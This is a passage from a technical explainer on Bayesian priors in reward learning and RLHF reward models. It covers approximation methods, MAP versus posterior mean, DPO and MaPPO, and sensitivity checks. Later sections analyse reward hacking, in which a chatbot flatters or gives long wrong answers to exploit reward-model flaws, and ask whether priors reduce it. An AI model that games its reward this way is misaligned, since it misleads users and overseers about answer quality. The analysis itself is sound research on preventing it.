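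*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the approximation only to the last layer of a neural network. That layer has about 512 parameters in the paper's language-model example. Unlike with a Gaussian process, the computation for this step doesn't grow with the cube of the number of comparisons. In one optimisation test with ten variables, a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000.

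When used to train a small language model, the method predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly after 1,400 comparisons, compared with 56.1% for standard training. It also used its uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, so the gain doesn't come from the approximation alone. The preferences came from another model rather than from people.

### Variational methods

A variational method searches a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, for the one closest to the posterior. It looks for the distribution q that maximises:

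average of log P(F | R) under q − KL divergence of q from the prior

The first term is higher when q fits the feedback well, and the second lowers the score as q moves away from the prior. Designers often choose a Gaussian or Gaussian process prior because the divergence between q and the prior then has a simple formula. A Gaussian q cannot represent a skewed posterior or one with several peaks.

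*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, a variational method that takes one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. However, AVRIL learns a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, so it underestimates the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with QVIRL, which learns a distribution over the Q-values. The paper compares the methods on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five short demonstrations for each.

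| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Reward earned (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

All three methods used the correct β and a prior that matched how the researchers had generated the rewards, so the differences come from the computation. All three could do worse with a wrong prior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

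AVRIL has a setting that controls how closely the rewards must agree with the Q-values. In a three-by-three grid, a value of 0.1 left the posterior almost the same as the prior, while 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty in eight of the nine states. A designer could easily mistake the effect of this setting for the effect of the prior.

QVIRL doesn't have this setting, but on large tasks it processes the data in small batches and needs a weight on the divergence from the prior. Doubling this weight has the same effect as halving the power in a tempered likelihood. QVIRL can also learn from raw video. With 20 demonstrations of Pong, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for a leading non-Bayesian method.

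### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of neural networks that learn from the same feedback but start from different random weights. Each network gives one reward function, and disagreement between the networks indicates uncertainty. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses an efficient version of this idea to choose comparisons. The system asks about the pair of options whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble.

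The random starting weights act as a prior. Suppose five coffee robots each learn a weighted sum of features, and their starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If none of the feedback involves a spill, ordinary training never changes the weight on spills. The five weights keep their random starting values, and there is a 50% chance that their average is positive, which would reward spills. The designer can inspect this prior by ranking the outcomes with the untrained networks. Adding a penalty on large weights would pull the weight on spills towards zero, but it would also reduce the disagreement between the five weights that signals uncertainty.

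An ensemble can also be overconfident about features that do appear in the feedback. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and there are enough mixed answers, all five robots converge on the same weights when they train on identical data, even if that data contains only a few noisy comparisons. Training each robot on a different random sample of the feedback restores some of the missing variation.

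### When the MAP estimate and the posterior mean disagree

Suppose the Robotaxi system has narrowed the six rankings to three. Each ranking assigns +6 to its first outcome, −1 to its second and −5 to its third.

| Ranking, best first | Posterior probability | Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, roadblock, parked car | 0.40 | +6 | −1 | −5 |
| Roadblock, parked car, passenger | 0.35 | −5 | +6 | −1 |
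| Roadblock, passenger, parked car | 0.25 | −1 | +6 | −5 |
| Posterior mean | | 0.4 | 3.2 | −3.6 |

The MAP estimate ranks passengers first, but the posterior mean ranks roadblocks first because the two less probable rankings both do, and their combined probability is 0.60. Under this posterior, the expected reward is 3.2 for each roadblock the vehicle hits and 0.4 for each passenger it picks up. The posterior mean's ranking also has a higher expected Kendall's tau, 0.50 compared with 0.37 for the MAP estimate.

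The MAP estimate is also more sensitive to the prior in this example. If the designer had given the second ranking 1.2 times as much prior weight, the MAP estimate would have put passengers last. The posterior mean would put passengers first only if the first ranking had more than twice its prior weight.

### Why the posterior mean minimises expected loss

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the posterior mean also minimises the expected loss, which is the average shortfall from optimal behaviour across the posterior. For any fixed policy, the total reward is a weighted sum of the state rewards:

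V(R) = w · R

The weights w depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state. Averaging V over the posterior therefore gives the policy's value under the average reward function. The policy with the highest value under that function also has the highest average value over the posterior, and so the smallest expected loss. The theorem as stated covers several ways of combining losses from different starting states, but this argument proves it only for their total or average.

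The candidates also need a common scale. If the first Robotaxi ranking used rewards ten times as large, its order and probability would stay the same, but the posterior mean would become 22.0 for passengers and −0.4 for roadblocks. The designer often cannot infer the scale of the rewards separately from β using feedback, and so has to fix the scale before averaging.

A designer may also care more about bad cases than about the average. Bajgar and colleagues tested policies that maximise the average reward over the worst 10% of the posterior. This raised the reward in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 with ValueWalk and from 49.0 to 49.7 with QVIRL. Both gains are smaller than the standard errors, so the test gives little reason to prefer these policies to ones based on the posterior mean.

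### When a MAP estimate is reasonable

Choi and Kim argue that the MAP estimate is generally better, because the posterior mean includes reward functions that conflict with the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a line, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. The demonstrator always tries to move right. The system copied the demonstrator when it acted on the MAP estimate, but when it acted on the posterior mean it chose to stay at the left end if it was there, even though the prior was centred on the true rewards.

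This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over the posterior and not any one true reward function. The problem also depends on β. With a moderate β, the system allows that the demonstrator may have made mistakes. If it assumed a perfect demonstrator, it would keep only reward functions that make the demonstrated policy optimal. These satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so their average does too, and the demonstrated policy would be optimal for the posterior mean.

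Choi and Kim's experiments support the MAP estimate less consistently than their text suggests. They compared it with the posterior mean on four grid problems. With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate lost less reward on all four. With a uniform prior, it lost less reward on three, but its feature weights were further from the true weights on all four. Some of the difference may come from the sampling program, which only approximates the posterior mean.

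A MAP estimate is a reasonable choice when the posterior has one narrow, fairly symmetrical peak, because the peak is then close to the mean. It is also useful when sampling would take too long, or when the designer needs a reward function from the list of candidates, which the mean may not be. For example, the Robotaxi averages of 0.4, 3.2 and −3.6 don't match any of the six candidates.

If posterior samples are available, the designer can rank the outcomes within each sample and count how often each order occurs. Looking at each outcome's reward separately can be misleading. In one of ValueWalk's tests, the demonstrations ended at a goal whose reward could have been positive or slightly negative. It was negative only in samples where other states also had negative rewards, in which case the demonstrator might have gone to the goal to escape them. Ranking the states within each sample preserves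 this connection.

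## Priors in reward models for language models

Developers usually train a chatbot on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The standard method has no explicit prior over reward functions, but several ordinary training choices act like one. Some researchers have recently proposed adding explicit priors.

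A reward model is normally a pretrained language model with a new final layer. The pretrained part turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of features, and the final layer combines these into a single reward. Training looks for the network weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −average of log σ( R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer) )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns a reward gap into a probability. Minimising this loss maximises the likelihood, so the result is a MAP estimate under a uniform prior over the network's weights.

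### Why three wins are too few

Suppose answer A beats answer B in all three comparisons between them. Widening the reward gap always makes these results more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. A Gaussian prior on the gap, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, gives a finite MAP estimate, which satisfies:

wins / (1 + exp(gap)) = gap / s²

The table shows the estimated gap and the predicted chance that the next person prefers A.

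| Prior on the gap | After 1 win out of 1 | After 3 wins out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite (100%) | Infinite (100%) |
| Gaussian, s = 2 | 1.04 (74%) | 1.76 (85%) |
| Gaussian, s = 1 | 0.40 (60%) | 0.88 (71%) |

The first column is closer to normal practice. Training data typically contain a single comparison per prompt (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*). One label can't show whether 55% or 99% of people would agree with it, so a reward model can learn the strength of a preference only from similar pairs.

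Suppose 100 pairs each offer a short and a long answer to a simple question, and people choose the short one in 70 of them. A network that treats the pairs alike will fit a reward gap of 0.85 between the two answers, which correctly predicts that people choose the short one 70% of the time. But a large network can also tell the pairs apart and fit every label perfectly by giving each pair an infinite gap, with 30 of the gaps in favour of the long answer. This second solution has a lower loss, so something other than the loss has to prevent it.

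### Priors that standard training leaves unstated

A weight penalty adds c times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Because the loss is an average over N comparisons, the prior's variance is 1/(2cN). With c at 0.001, the standard deviation is 1 for 500 comparisons and 0.1 for 50,000. A designer who collects more data without changing c therefore narrows the prior, even though a true prior doesn't depend on the amount of feedback.

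Early stopping has a similar effect. Suppose the gap between A and B starts at zero, and each training step raises it by 0.1 times the slope of the log likelihood. If A wins all three comparisons, the gap is 0.85 after 7 steps, 3.3 after 100 and 5.7 after 1,000. Stopping at 7 steps gives nearly the same estimate as the Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1. Hong, Tang and Wang train for a single pass through their data, so how far the gaps grow depends partly on the learning rate.

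The pretrained network probably matters more than either of these, because it determines which answers have similar features and therefore which labels affect one another. It may also contain built-in preferences. Hong, Tang and Wang start from language models without chat training, because such training could bias the reward model towards particular preferences.

In the second stage, developers usually penalise the chatbot for straying from a reference model, which is normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, give the standard solution, where κ is the weight of the penalty:

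P(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × exp( R(answer) / κ )

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one unit higher. When κ is 1, the trained chatbot flatters 23% of the time, and when κ is 0.1, it almost always does. The reference model is a prior over answers, not over reward functions, so it limits how much the chatbot exploits a mistake in the reward model but doesn't correct the mistake.

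### Prior knowledge as a coefficient on the rejected answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

R(answer) = κ log( P(answer) / P_ref(answer) )

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the Bradley-Terry loss trains the chatbot directly. The loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so training can lower it by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the question is how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers correctly say 12 minutes, yet DPO made both much less probable.

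| | Log probability of the preferred answer | Log probability of the rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

MaPPO (maximum a posteriori preference optimisation) adds a coefficient Δ to the rejected answer's reward:

loss = −log σ( R(preferred) − Δ × R(rejected) )

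An existing reward model scores the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the difference between their scores. The printer answers scored 0.95 and 0.91, so Δ is 0.04. With Δ this small, lowering the rejected answer's reward reduces the loss much less than raising the preferred answer's reward by the same amount. When Δ is 1, the method is the same as DPO.

Lan and colleagues derive the coefficient from a formula they call a prior, but the formula depends on which answer the person chose, because the coefficient always applies to the rejected one. A Bayesian prior has to be fixed before the feedback arrives, so MaPPO's term is better described as a regulariser. The term also does not make the best-fitting gap finite, because making the rejected answer less probable always lowers the loss unless Δ is zero. This may be why the second printer answer still fell to −321.1.

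The method may also count evidence twice. In the runs where the chatbot repeatedly generates new answers, a reward model scores eight answers to each prompt. These scores are used both to pick the preferred and rejected answers, which are the best and worst of the eight, and to supply Δ.

It works well as a regulariser. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers, a Qwen chatbot with 7 billion parameters had a win rate of 38.2% with MaPPO, compared with 32.0% with DPO. In a human evaluation, most raters preferred the MaPPO answer on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts. DPO made both answers less probable in 75.9% of test pairs with Δ of at most 0.1, compared with 22.6% for MaPPO.

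It is less clear that the prior knowledge caused the improvement. MaPPO still helped when Δ came from a reward model near the bottom of a public ranking. Lan and colleagues also tested RPO, which trains the chatbot's reward gap to match the existing reward model's gap. RPO is closer to a Gaussian prior centred on that gap, yet it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by less than one point. Much of MaPPO's benefit may therefore come from penalising rejected answers less. Using the same coefficient for every pair would test this.

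### Priors on the parts of a reward

Two proposals from 2026 divide the reward into parts and put priors on those. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward from 1,024 factors:

R(answer) = Σ θₖ Φₖ

Here θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in the answer, and Φₖ is a weight that all answers share. Both are non-negative and have a Gamma prior, which with the paper's settings is proportional to exp(−θ) or exp(−Φ). This is the positive half of a Laplace prior, so it favours rewards that depend on only a few factors. Because the weights can't be negative, the network has to represent a flaw as a lack of something good.

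Training uses a variational method, which maximises:

average log likelihood − η × (KL divergence of θ from its prior + KL divergence of Φ from its prior)

The prior on the shared weights Φ should count once in total, so when the objective is averaged over N comparisons, the divergence for Φ should have a coefficient of 1/N. Duan and colleagues set this coefficient, η, to 0.00001. That is 0.4 times the Bayesian value for 40,000 comparisons, so the term is close to a true prior, but it would be four times too strong for 400,000. The prior on the θ values should count once per answer, because each value belongs to a single answer. If the program averages their divergences over each batch, it applies this prior at one hundred-thousandth of full strength, which makes it a very weak regulariser.

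The reward model learned better from limited and noisy data. With 40,000 comparisons and a small Gemma network, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% with standard training to 74.2%. On RewardBench, a separate set of tests, it rose from 64.5% to 72.5%, and a model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a standard one trained on 20,000.

However, the strength of the prior seems to have made little difference. When Duan and colleagues made η ten times smaller, RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same, at 72.7%. This suggests that most of the improvement on that test came from the non-negative factors themselves. Using these factors also involves an assumption about which reward functions are possible, but η doesn't control that assumption.

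Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, start from the idea that people first decide which objectives matter for a prompt, such as safety or helpfulness, and then judge the answers. Their network infers a set of objective weights w from the prompt, and a set of features z from the prompt and each answer. The prior on w is a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights add up to 1. With three objectives and all parameters set to 1, each weight averages 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.24. With all parameters set to 10, the standard deviation is only 0.08, so the prior favours nearly equal weights. The features have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each comparison, training maximises:

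log P(preferred over rejected) − KL divergence of w − KL divergence of z for each answer

The divergences have full weight, so for a single comparison these are priors in the Bayesian sense. But they describe how someone judges one prompt, not what people want in general. The network that turns w and z into a reward has no prior of its own. The objective applies the priors to every comparison, so more data doesn't reduce their influence on a new prompt.

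A further term trains w to match the preferred answer's scores on each objective. In the UltraFeedback dataset that Liu and colleagues use, these scores come from GPT-4. But a high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective decided the comparison. If both answers are perfectly safe and one is preferred because it is more helpful, its high safety score still raises the weight on safety.

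Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods and prove a limit on the model's error on new comparisons. The limit adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty ≈ √( total KL divergence / 2N )

The total divergence is a sum over all N comparisons, so it grows with the training sample. A large sample therefore does not guarantee a small penalty, contrary to the paper's argument. If the divergence averages 0.5 per comparison, the penalty stays near 0.5 however much data there is, and a limit that high is nearly uninformative about a choice between two answers. Keeping the penalty below 0.1 would require an average divergence below 0.02, which would leave w and z almost unchanged from their priors.

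### Examples that steer the reward model

The reward model of Hong, Tang and Wang can adapt to new preferences without further training. Its input includes a few example comparisons, followed by the answers it has to judge. For each pair of answers, it produces a Beta distribution over the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The loss includes a KL divergence from a uniform prior on this probability, multiplied by λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the input.

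The paper proves that for a single labelled pair, the best prediction is finite:

predicted probability = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

If λ/N is 1, this gives 2/3, the ordinary Bayesian estimate after one win under a uniform prior. The researchers mostly use a λ of 0.1, which makes the prior much weaker.

| Examples in the input | λ/N | One label counts as | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian estimate | 1 | 1 label | 67% |
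| 1 | 0.1 | 10 labels | 92% |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 80 labels | 98.8% |
| 16 | 0.00625 | 160 labels | 99.4% |

The reasoning behind λ/N is that a model with more examples can be more confident. Extra examples therefore multiply the weight of the label, even if they contradict it. In a Bayesian calculation, the examples would instead change the prediction before the label is known, and the label would still count once. This makes the term a weak, tempered prior. After training, the network's starting belief about a new person comes mostly from the preferences in its training data, not from the uniform distribution.

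Even so, this study provides the clearest evidence that a prior term can help, because it compares versions that differ only in that term. The researchers reversed some of the example comparisons and measured how closely the share of reversed predictions matched the share of reversed examples. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the divergence term, 0.14 when the term had a fixed weight of 0.1, and 0.10 when its weight was λ/N. Bradley-Terry training on the same examples had an error of 0.26.

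The advantage in ordinary accuracy was much smaller. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer better answers, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64 examples, while a standard reward model scored 70.2% with none. But when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy, so Hong, Tang and Wang recommend restricting who can supply examples.

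### Sharing a prior across people

A more direct way to adapt to individuals is to learn a range of preferences from many people and then find each new user's place within it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds on low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few basis reward functions and represents each person as a weighted sum of them:

R(answer) = w₁V₁(answer) + w₂V₂(answer) + …

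All users share the basis functions V, so a new user's feedback only has to determine the weights. Freedman cites an earlier finding that as few as ten comparisons can be enough.

Restricting everyone to the same basis functions is a strong prior. In the original method, the weights are also non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose V₁ scores short answers 2 units above long ones, and V₂ does the reverse. The gap between a new user's scores for short and long answers must then lie between −2 and 2. If the user chooses the short answer three times out of three, the best-fitting gap is 2, which predicts a short answer 88% of the time. The range learned from other people keeps the estimate finite without a separate prior on the gap.

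The same restriction can make predictions worse for someone unlike the people in the training data. Suppose both basis functions score polite answers 1 unit above blunt ones, because everyone in the original group liked politeness. For a new user who prefers bluntness, every permitted set of weights still scores polite answers 1 unit higher. The model will predict that this user prefers the polite answer 73% of the time, even after the user has chosen the blunt one a hundred times.

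Freedman allows negative weights, so the model can represent opposite tastes. This removes the limit on the gap, so three wins out of three can again produce an infinite estimate. A Gaussian prior centred on the average weights of earlier users would keep the estimate finite and still let unusual users differ. Neither change helps if a user cares about something the basis functions ignore, such as whether an answer cites its sources.

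This limitation matters because Freedman wants to keep AI systems up to date as values change. Freedman proposes collecting new comparisons from time to time and refitting the weights, while leaving the basis functions fixed. The method is tested on simulated people whose weights on equality centre on −1.0 for 16th-century traditionalists, −0.3 for 16th-century reformists and 1.2 for 21st-century progressives. Negative weights let the model follow such a reversal, but it would miss a new concern that the original basis functions didn't capture.

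### Whether these priors reduce reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot's answers score well without being better, for example because the reward model favours long answers. An infinite reward gap can make the problem worse, but making all the gaps smaller isn't enough to solve it. Suppose a reward model gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.6. A short correct answer with correctness 1 and length 0 scores 1, while a long wrong answer with correctness 0 and length 3 scores 1.8. Halving both weights would halve the gap, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

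| Weights on correctness and length | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Both halved: 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both reduced by 0.5: 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Halving both weights still ranks the wrong answer first. It only makes the chatbot pursue the reward less strongly, as a larger penalty for diverging from the reference model would. Subtracting the same amount from both weights, which is roughly what a Laplace or Gamma prior does, ranks the correct answer first. This works only because length had the smaller weight. If the feedback had given length the larger weight, the prior would have reduced the correctness weight to zero first.

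Duan and colleagues found some evidence of this benefit. They tested their model on pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 with standard training to 0.123. However, accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

They also report a test in which the reward model picks the best of many answers and a separate "gold" reward model judges the choice. As the number of answers grew, the standard model's choices diverged from the gold model's judgement, while the non-negative model's did not. This is direct evidence that the non-negative model resists one form of reward hacking, although the gold model is itself a reward model and may share some of the same flaws.

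The evidence from training chatbots is mixed. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train two chatbots and tested them on eight benchmarks. The paper gives average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points over the original chatbots, but the individual scores in its table average to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. About two thirds of the first gain comes from a single trivia test. Two experts also compared answers to 50 prompts. They preferred the first trained chatbot in 51% of their judgements and the original in 31%. This comparison doesn't show how much the prior contributed, because it was with the original chatbot and not one trained with a standard reward model.

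Hong, Tang and Wang trained a chatbot to solve mathematics problems, where correct answers are easy to check. It scored 53.8% with their reward model at λ = 0.1 and 51.4% with a standard reward model. With a stronger prior (λ = 0.5), it scored 50.2%. The two reward models also used different pretrained networks, so the gain of 2.4 points may not come from the prior. To argue that their method counters reward hacking, they rely mainly on a proof that the best prediction is finite, but a finite prediction doesn't guarantee that the better answer scores higher.

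Freedman suggests that a jury of personal reward models may resist reward hacking, because a chatbot would have to exploit flaws in many models at once. This should help with flaws that affect only a few people's weights. But all the models use the same basis functions, so if those functions score long answers too highly, most of the models will too.

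## Testing whether the feedback or the prior decided the ranking

An inferred ranking looks the same whether it came mostly from the feedback or mostly from the prior. Someone judging the result can find out which by changing the prior and checking whether the ranking changes. If it does, the person may not have given enough feedback yet, or the prior may determine the ranking however much feedback they give.

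### Simulating feedback from the prior

A designer can test a prior before anyone gives feedback. The designer draws a reward function from the prior, uses the likelihood to simulate the answers a person with that reward function would give, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the simulated people answer in ways that real people don't, either the prior or the noise level is wrong.

Statisticians call the distribution of these simulated answers the prior predictive distribution, and Whelan uses it to compare priors for the Bradley-Terry model. If each simulated person compares the same two options ten times, a uniform prior over the win probability makes every number of wins from zero to ten equally likely. The table shows how often all ten answers agree under five priors, with β set to 1.

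| Prior | Chance that all ten answers agree |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, σ = 1 | 12% |
| Uniform over win probability | 18% |
| Jeffreys | 35% |
| Independent Gaussian, σ = 5 | 69% |
| Haldane | 100% |

The 69% confirms that a σ of 5 is too extreme for most kinds of feedback. In the limit, the Haldane prior gives mixed answers zero probability.

The simulation tests the prior and the noise level together. A σ of 5 with a β of 0.2 produces the same answers as a σ of 1 with a β of 1, so plausible answers don't show that either setting is right by itself. The designer can also feed the simulated answers back into the system. If the system rarely recovers the rankings that produced them, the same amount of real feedback probably won't determine the ranking.

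### Rerunning the inference from other priors

Once real feedback is available, the designer can rerun the inference from several priors, as in the Robotaxi prior test. These should include a uniform prior, the designer's own prior and one that favours a near miss. A prior that favours the reversed ranking is a weak test, because feedback often rules that ranking out quickly. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true ranking, so the designer can create a near miss by swapping two neighbouring outcomes in the inferred ranking, then give it a prior probability of 0.9. A ranking of five outcomes has four such near misses. If the inference still returns the near miss, the feedback was too weak to determine the order of those two outcomes.

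With only a few candidates, the designer can skip the reruns and divide the posterior odds between two rankings by their prior odds. This gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence from the feedback alone. If the ratio is 9 to 7, a mild prior preference for the other ranking would reverse the result, but if it is 5,000 to 1, even prior odds of 45 to 1 for the other ranking would not. Publishing these ratios lets readers apply their own priors.

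All the reruns use the same candidates and likelihood, so they can't be used to detect that the true reward function is missing from the candidates or that the model of the person is wrong.

### Strengthening and weakening the prior slightly

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a check that needs no new priors. It raises the existing prior to a power α close to 1:

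P(R | F) ∝ P(F | R) × P(R)^α

A power α above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. For two candidates, α multiplies the prior log odds. In the original coffee robot example, the prior contributed −1.386 to the log odds of "carpet" and the feedback contributed +1.099, so "speed" ranked first. With α at 0.5, the total becomes +0.405 and "carpet" has a probability of 60%. The order reverses when α falls below 0.79, so the original ranking depended on the exact strength of the prior.

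The designer then does the same to the likelihood. Squaring it is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of independent observations.

A designer who already has samples from the posterior can run the check without sampling again. Multiplying each sample's weight by P(R)^(α − 1) approximates the posterior under the prior raised to the power α. When α is 2, for example, each sample's weight is proportional to its prior probability. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few samples have most of the weight, and the researchers' software warns the user when this happens.

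Kallioinen and colleagues measure how far the posterior moves on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat a rate of 0.05 or more per doubling of α as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal distribution, this corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations. The pattern of sensitivity suggests a cause:

- If only the likelihood's power matters, the feedback determined the result.
- If both powers matter, the prior and the feedback probably conflict, especially if strengthening them moves the estimate in opposite directions.
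- If the prior's power matters much more than the likelihood's, the feedback contains little information about that quantity. This can happen when someone has chosen the same option every time.

In one example, the researchers predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the check showed a conflict for wrist size, with a score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrists vary much less in size than abdomens, so the wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the prior was pulling it towards zero. When the researchers scaled each prior to its measurement, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the conflict disappeared. The same problem can occur in reward learning when features vary by very different amounts.

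Raising a uniform prior to a different power leaves it uniform, so this check can't show whether a result depends on it. Candidate reward functions with a prior probability of zero also stay at zero. Changing the power of a Gaussian prior doesn't move its centre, so the designer still needs to try priors centred elsewhere.

Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings stop. A prior tuned this way already reflects the feedback, so the system would count the feedback twice. If the designer chose the prior deliberately from good evidence, a conflict between the prior and the feedback may be a reason to examine the feedback rather than change the prior.

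### An example with three outcomes

Suppose the coffee robot has inferred rewards for three bad outcomes: dirty carpets, late deliveries and spills. Each is measured relative to a clean, punctual delivery, which has a reward of 0. Late deliveries have an informed prior because the designer had evidence that people hate waiting. The other two have a default prior centred on zero. The feedback included dirty carpets and late deliveries but no spills. The table gives means and standard deviations, with all distributions treated as Gaussian and the three rewards as independent.

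| | Dirty carpet | Late delivery | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 ± 2 | −3 ± 0.5 | 0 ± 2 |
| Feedback alone | −1.5 ± 0.3 | −0.6 ± 0.5 | No information |
| Posterior | −1.47 ± 0.30 | −1.80 ± 0.35 | 0 ± 2 |
| Posterior with the prior's power at 0.5 | −1.48 ± 0.30 | −1.40 ± 0.41 | 0 ± 2.83 |
| Posterior with the prior's power at 2 | −1.44 ± 0.29 | −2.20 ± 0.29 | 0 ± 1.41 |
| Posterior with the likelihood's power at 2 | −1.48 ± 0.21 | −1.40 ± 0.29 | 0 ± 2 |

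The posterior ranks the spill first, the dirty carpet second and the late delivery last. The estimate for the dirty carpet came from the feedback, since changing the prior's strength hardly moves it.

For late deliveries, the prior and the feedback conflict. Doubling the prior's power lowers the estimate by 0.40, and doubling the likelihood's power raises it by the same amount. Halving the prior's power is enough to rank a late delivery above a dirty carpet, so their original order came from the prior. The designer should find out whether the earlier evidence came from people unlike this one, or whether the system is misinterpreting this person's feedback. If the feedback is right, about 1.7 times as much of it would reverse the order without changing the prior.

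The spill's posterior is identical to its prior, so the robot treats a spill as no worse than a perfect delivery. The spill's average reward is zero in every row, and it always ranks first. Changing the two powers exposes the problem only in the standard deviation, which changes with the prior's power but not with the likelihood's. The ranking alone would make the result look secure. Rerunning the inference with the spill's prior centred on −5 would put the spill last.

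### A feature that never varies

More feedback of the same kind would correct the prior on late deliveries but not the prior on spills. Write c for the reward of a dirty carpet and s for the reward of a spill. If none of the feedback involves a spill, the likelihood depends on c but not on s. If the prior also treats the two as independent, then:

P(c, s | F) ∝ P(F | c) × P(c) × P(s)

Summing over all values of c gives P(s | F) = P(s), so the posterior for the spill equals its prior regardless of the number of comparisons.

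The result is different if the prior links the two rewards. A designer who expects people who mind dirty carpets to mind spills too might give c and s a correlation of 0.8. The same feedback then moves the spill's reward from 0 ± 2 to −1.17 ± 1.22. With unlimited feedback about carpets, the estimate would settle at −1.2 ± 1.2. With a correlation of −0.8, the same feedback would make the estimate positive. A difference between prior and posterior therefore doesn't prove that the person revealed anything about spills. A designer can also create such a link without noticing, for example by using a prior that makes the weights add up to 1.

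The feedback can also determine a combination of rewards but not its parts. For example, the robot may learn only the total reward for a stretch of corridor. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest checking the quantities that matter for the application. For a reward learner, these are usually the differences in reward among the outcomes the robot will have to choose from.

The designer can check whether more feedback could help by comparing how probable each answer would be under two candidate reward functions. If the probabilities match for every question the system could ask, no amount of that kind of feedback can distinguish the candidates. If they match only for the questions asked so far, a new question may distinguish them. In the spill example, the robot could ask the person to compare a late delivery with one that spills.

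### What each kind of feedback can reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove which differences between reward functions no amount of feedback can reveal, even with a correct model of the person. Two kinds of change to a reward function are especially hard to detect.

Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

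Here Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. If the person leaves one step later, discounting reduces the penalty to 9, so the two cancel. The new reward function leads to the same behaviour as the original, even though it seems to describe someone who loves entering kitchens.

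The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. Suppose carrying a full tray succeeds 90% of the time and causes a spill the other 10%. A reward of 1 for success and −1 for a spill averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 8 for a spill. Demonstrations cannot distinguish these reward functions, although the second rewards spills.

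The table summarises the results. No kind of feedback reveals the rewards of events that cannot happen.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What else stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann person with a known β | Potential shaping, and how reward is split between an action's possible results |
| Demonstrations by a perfectly rational person | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
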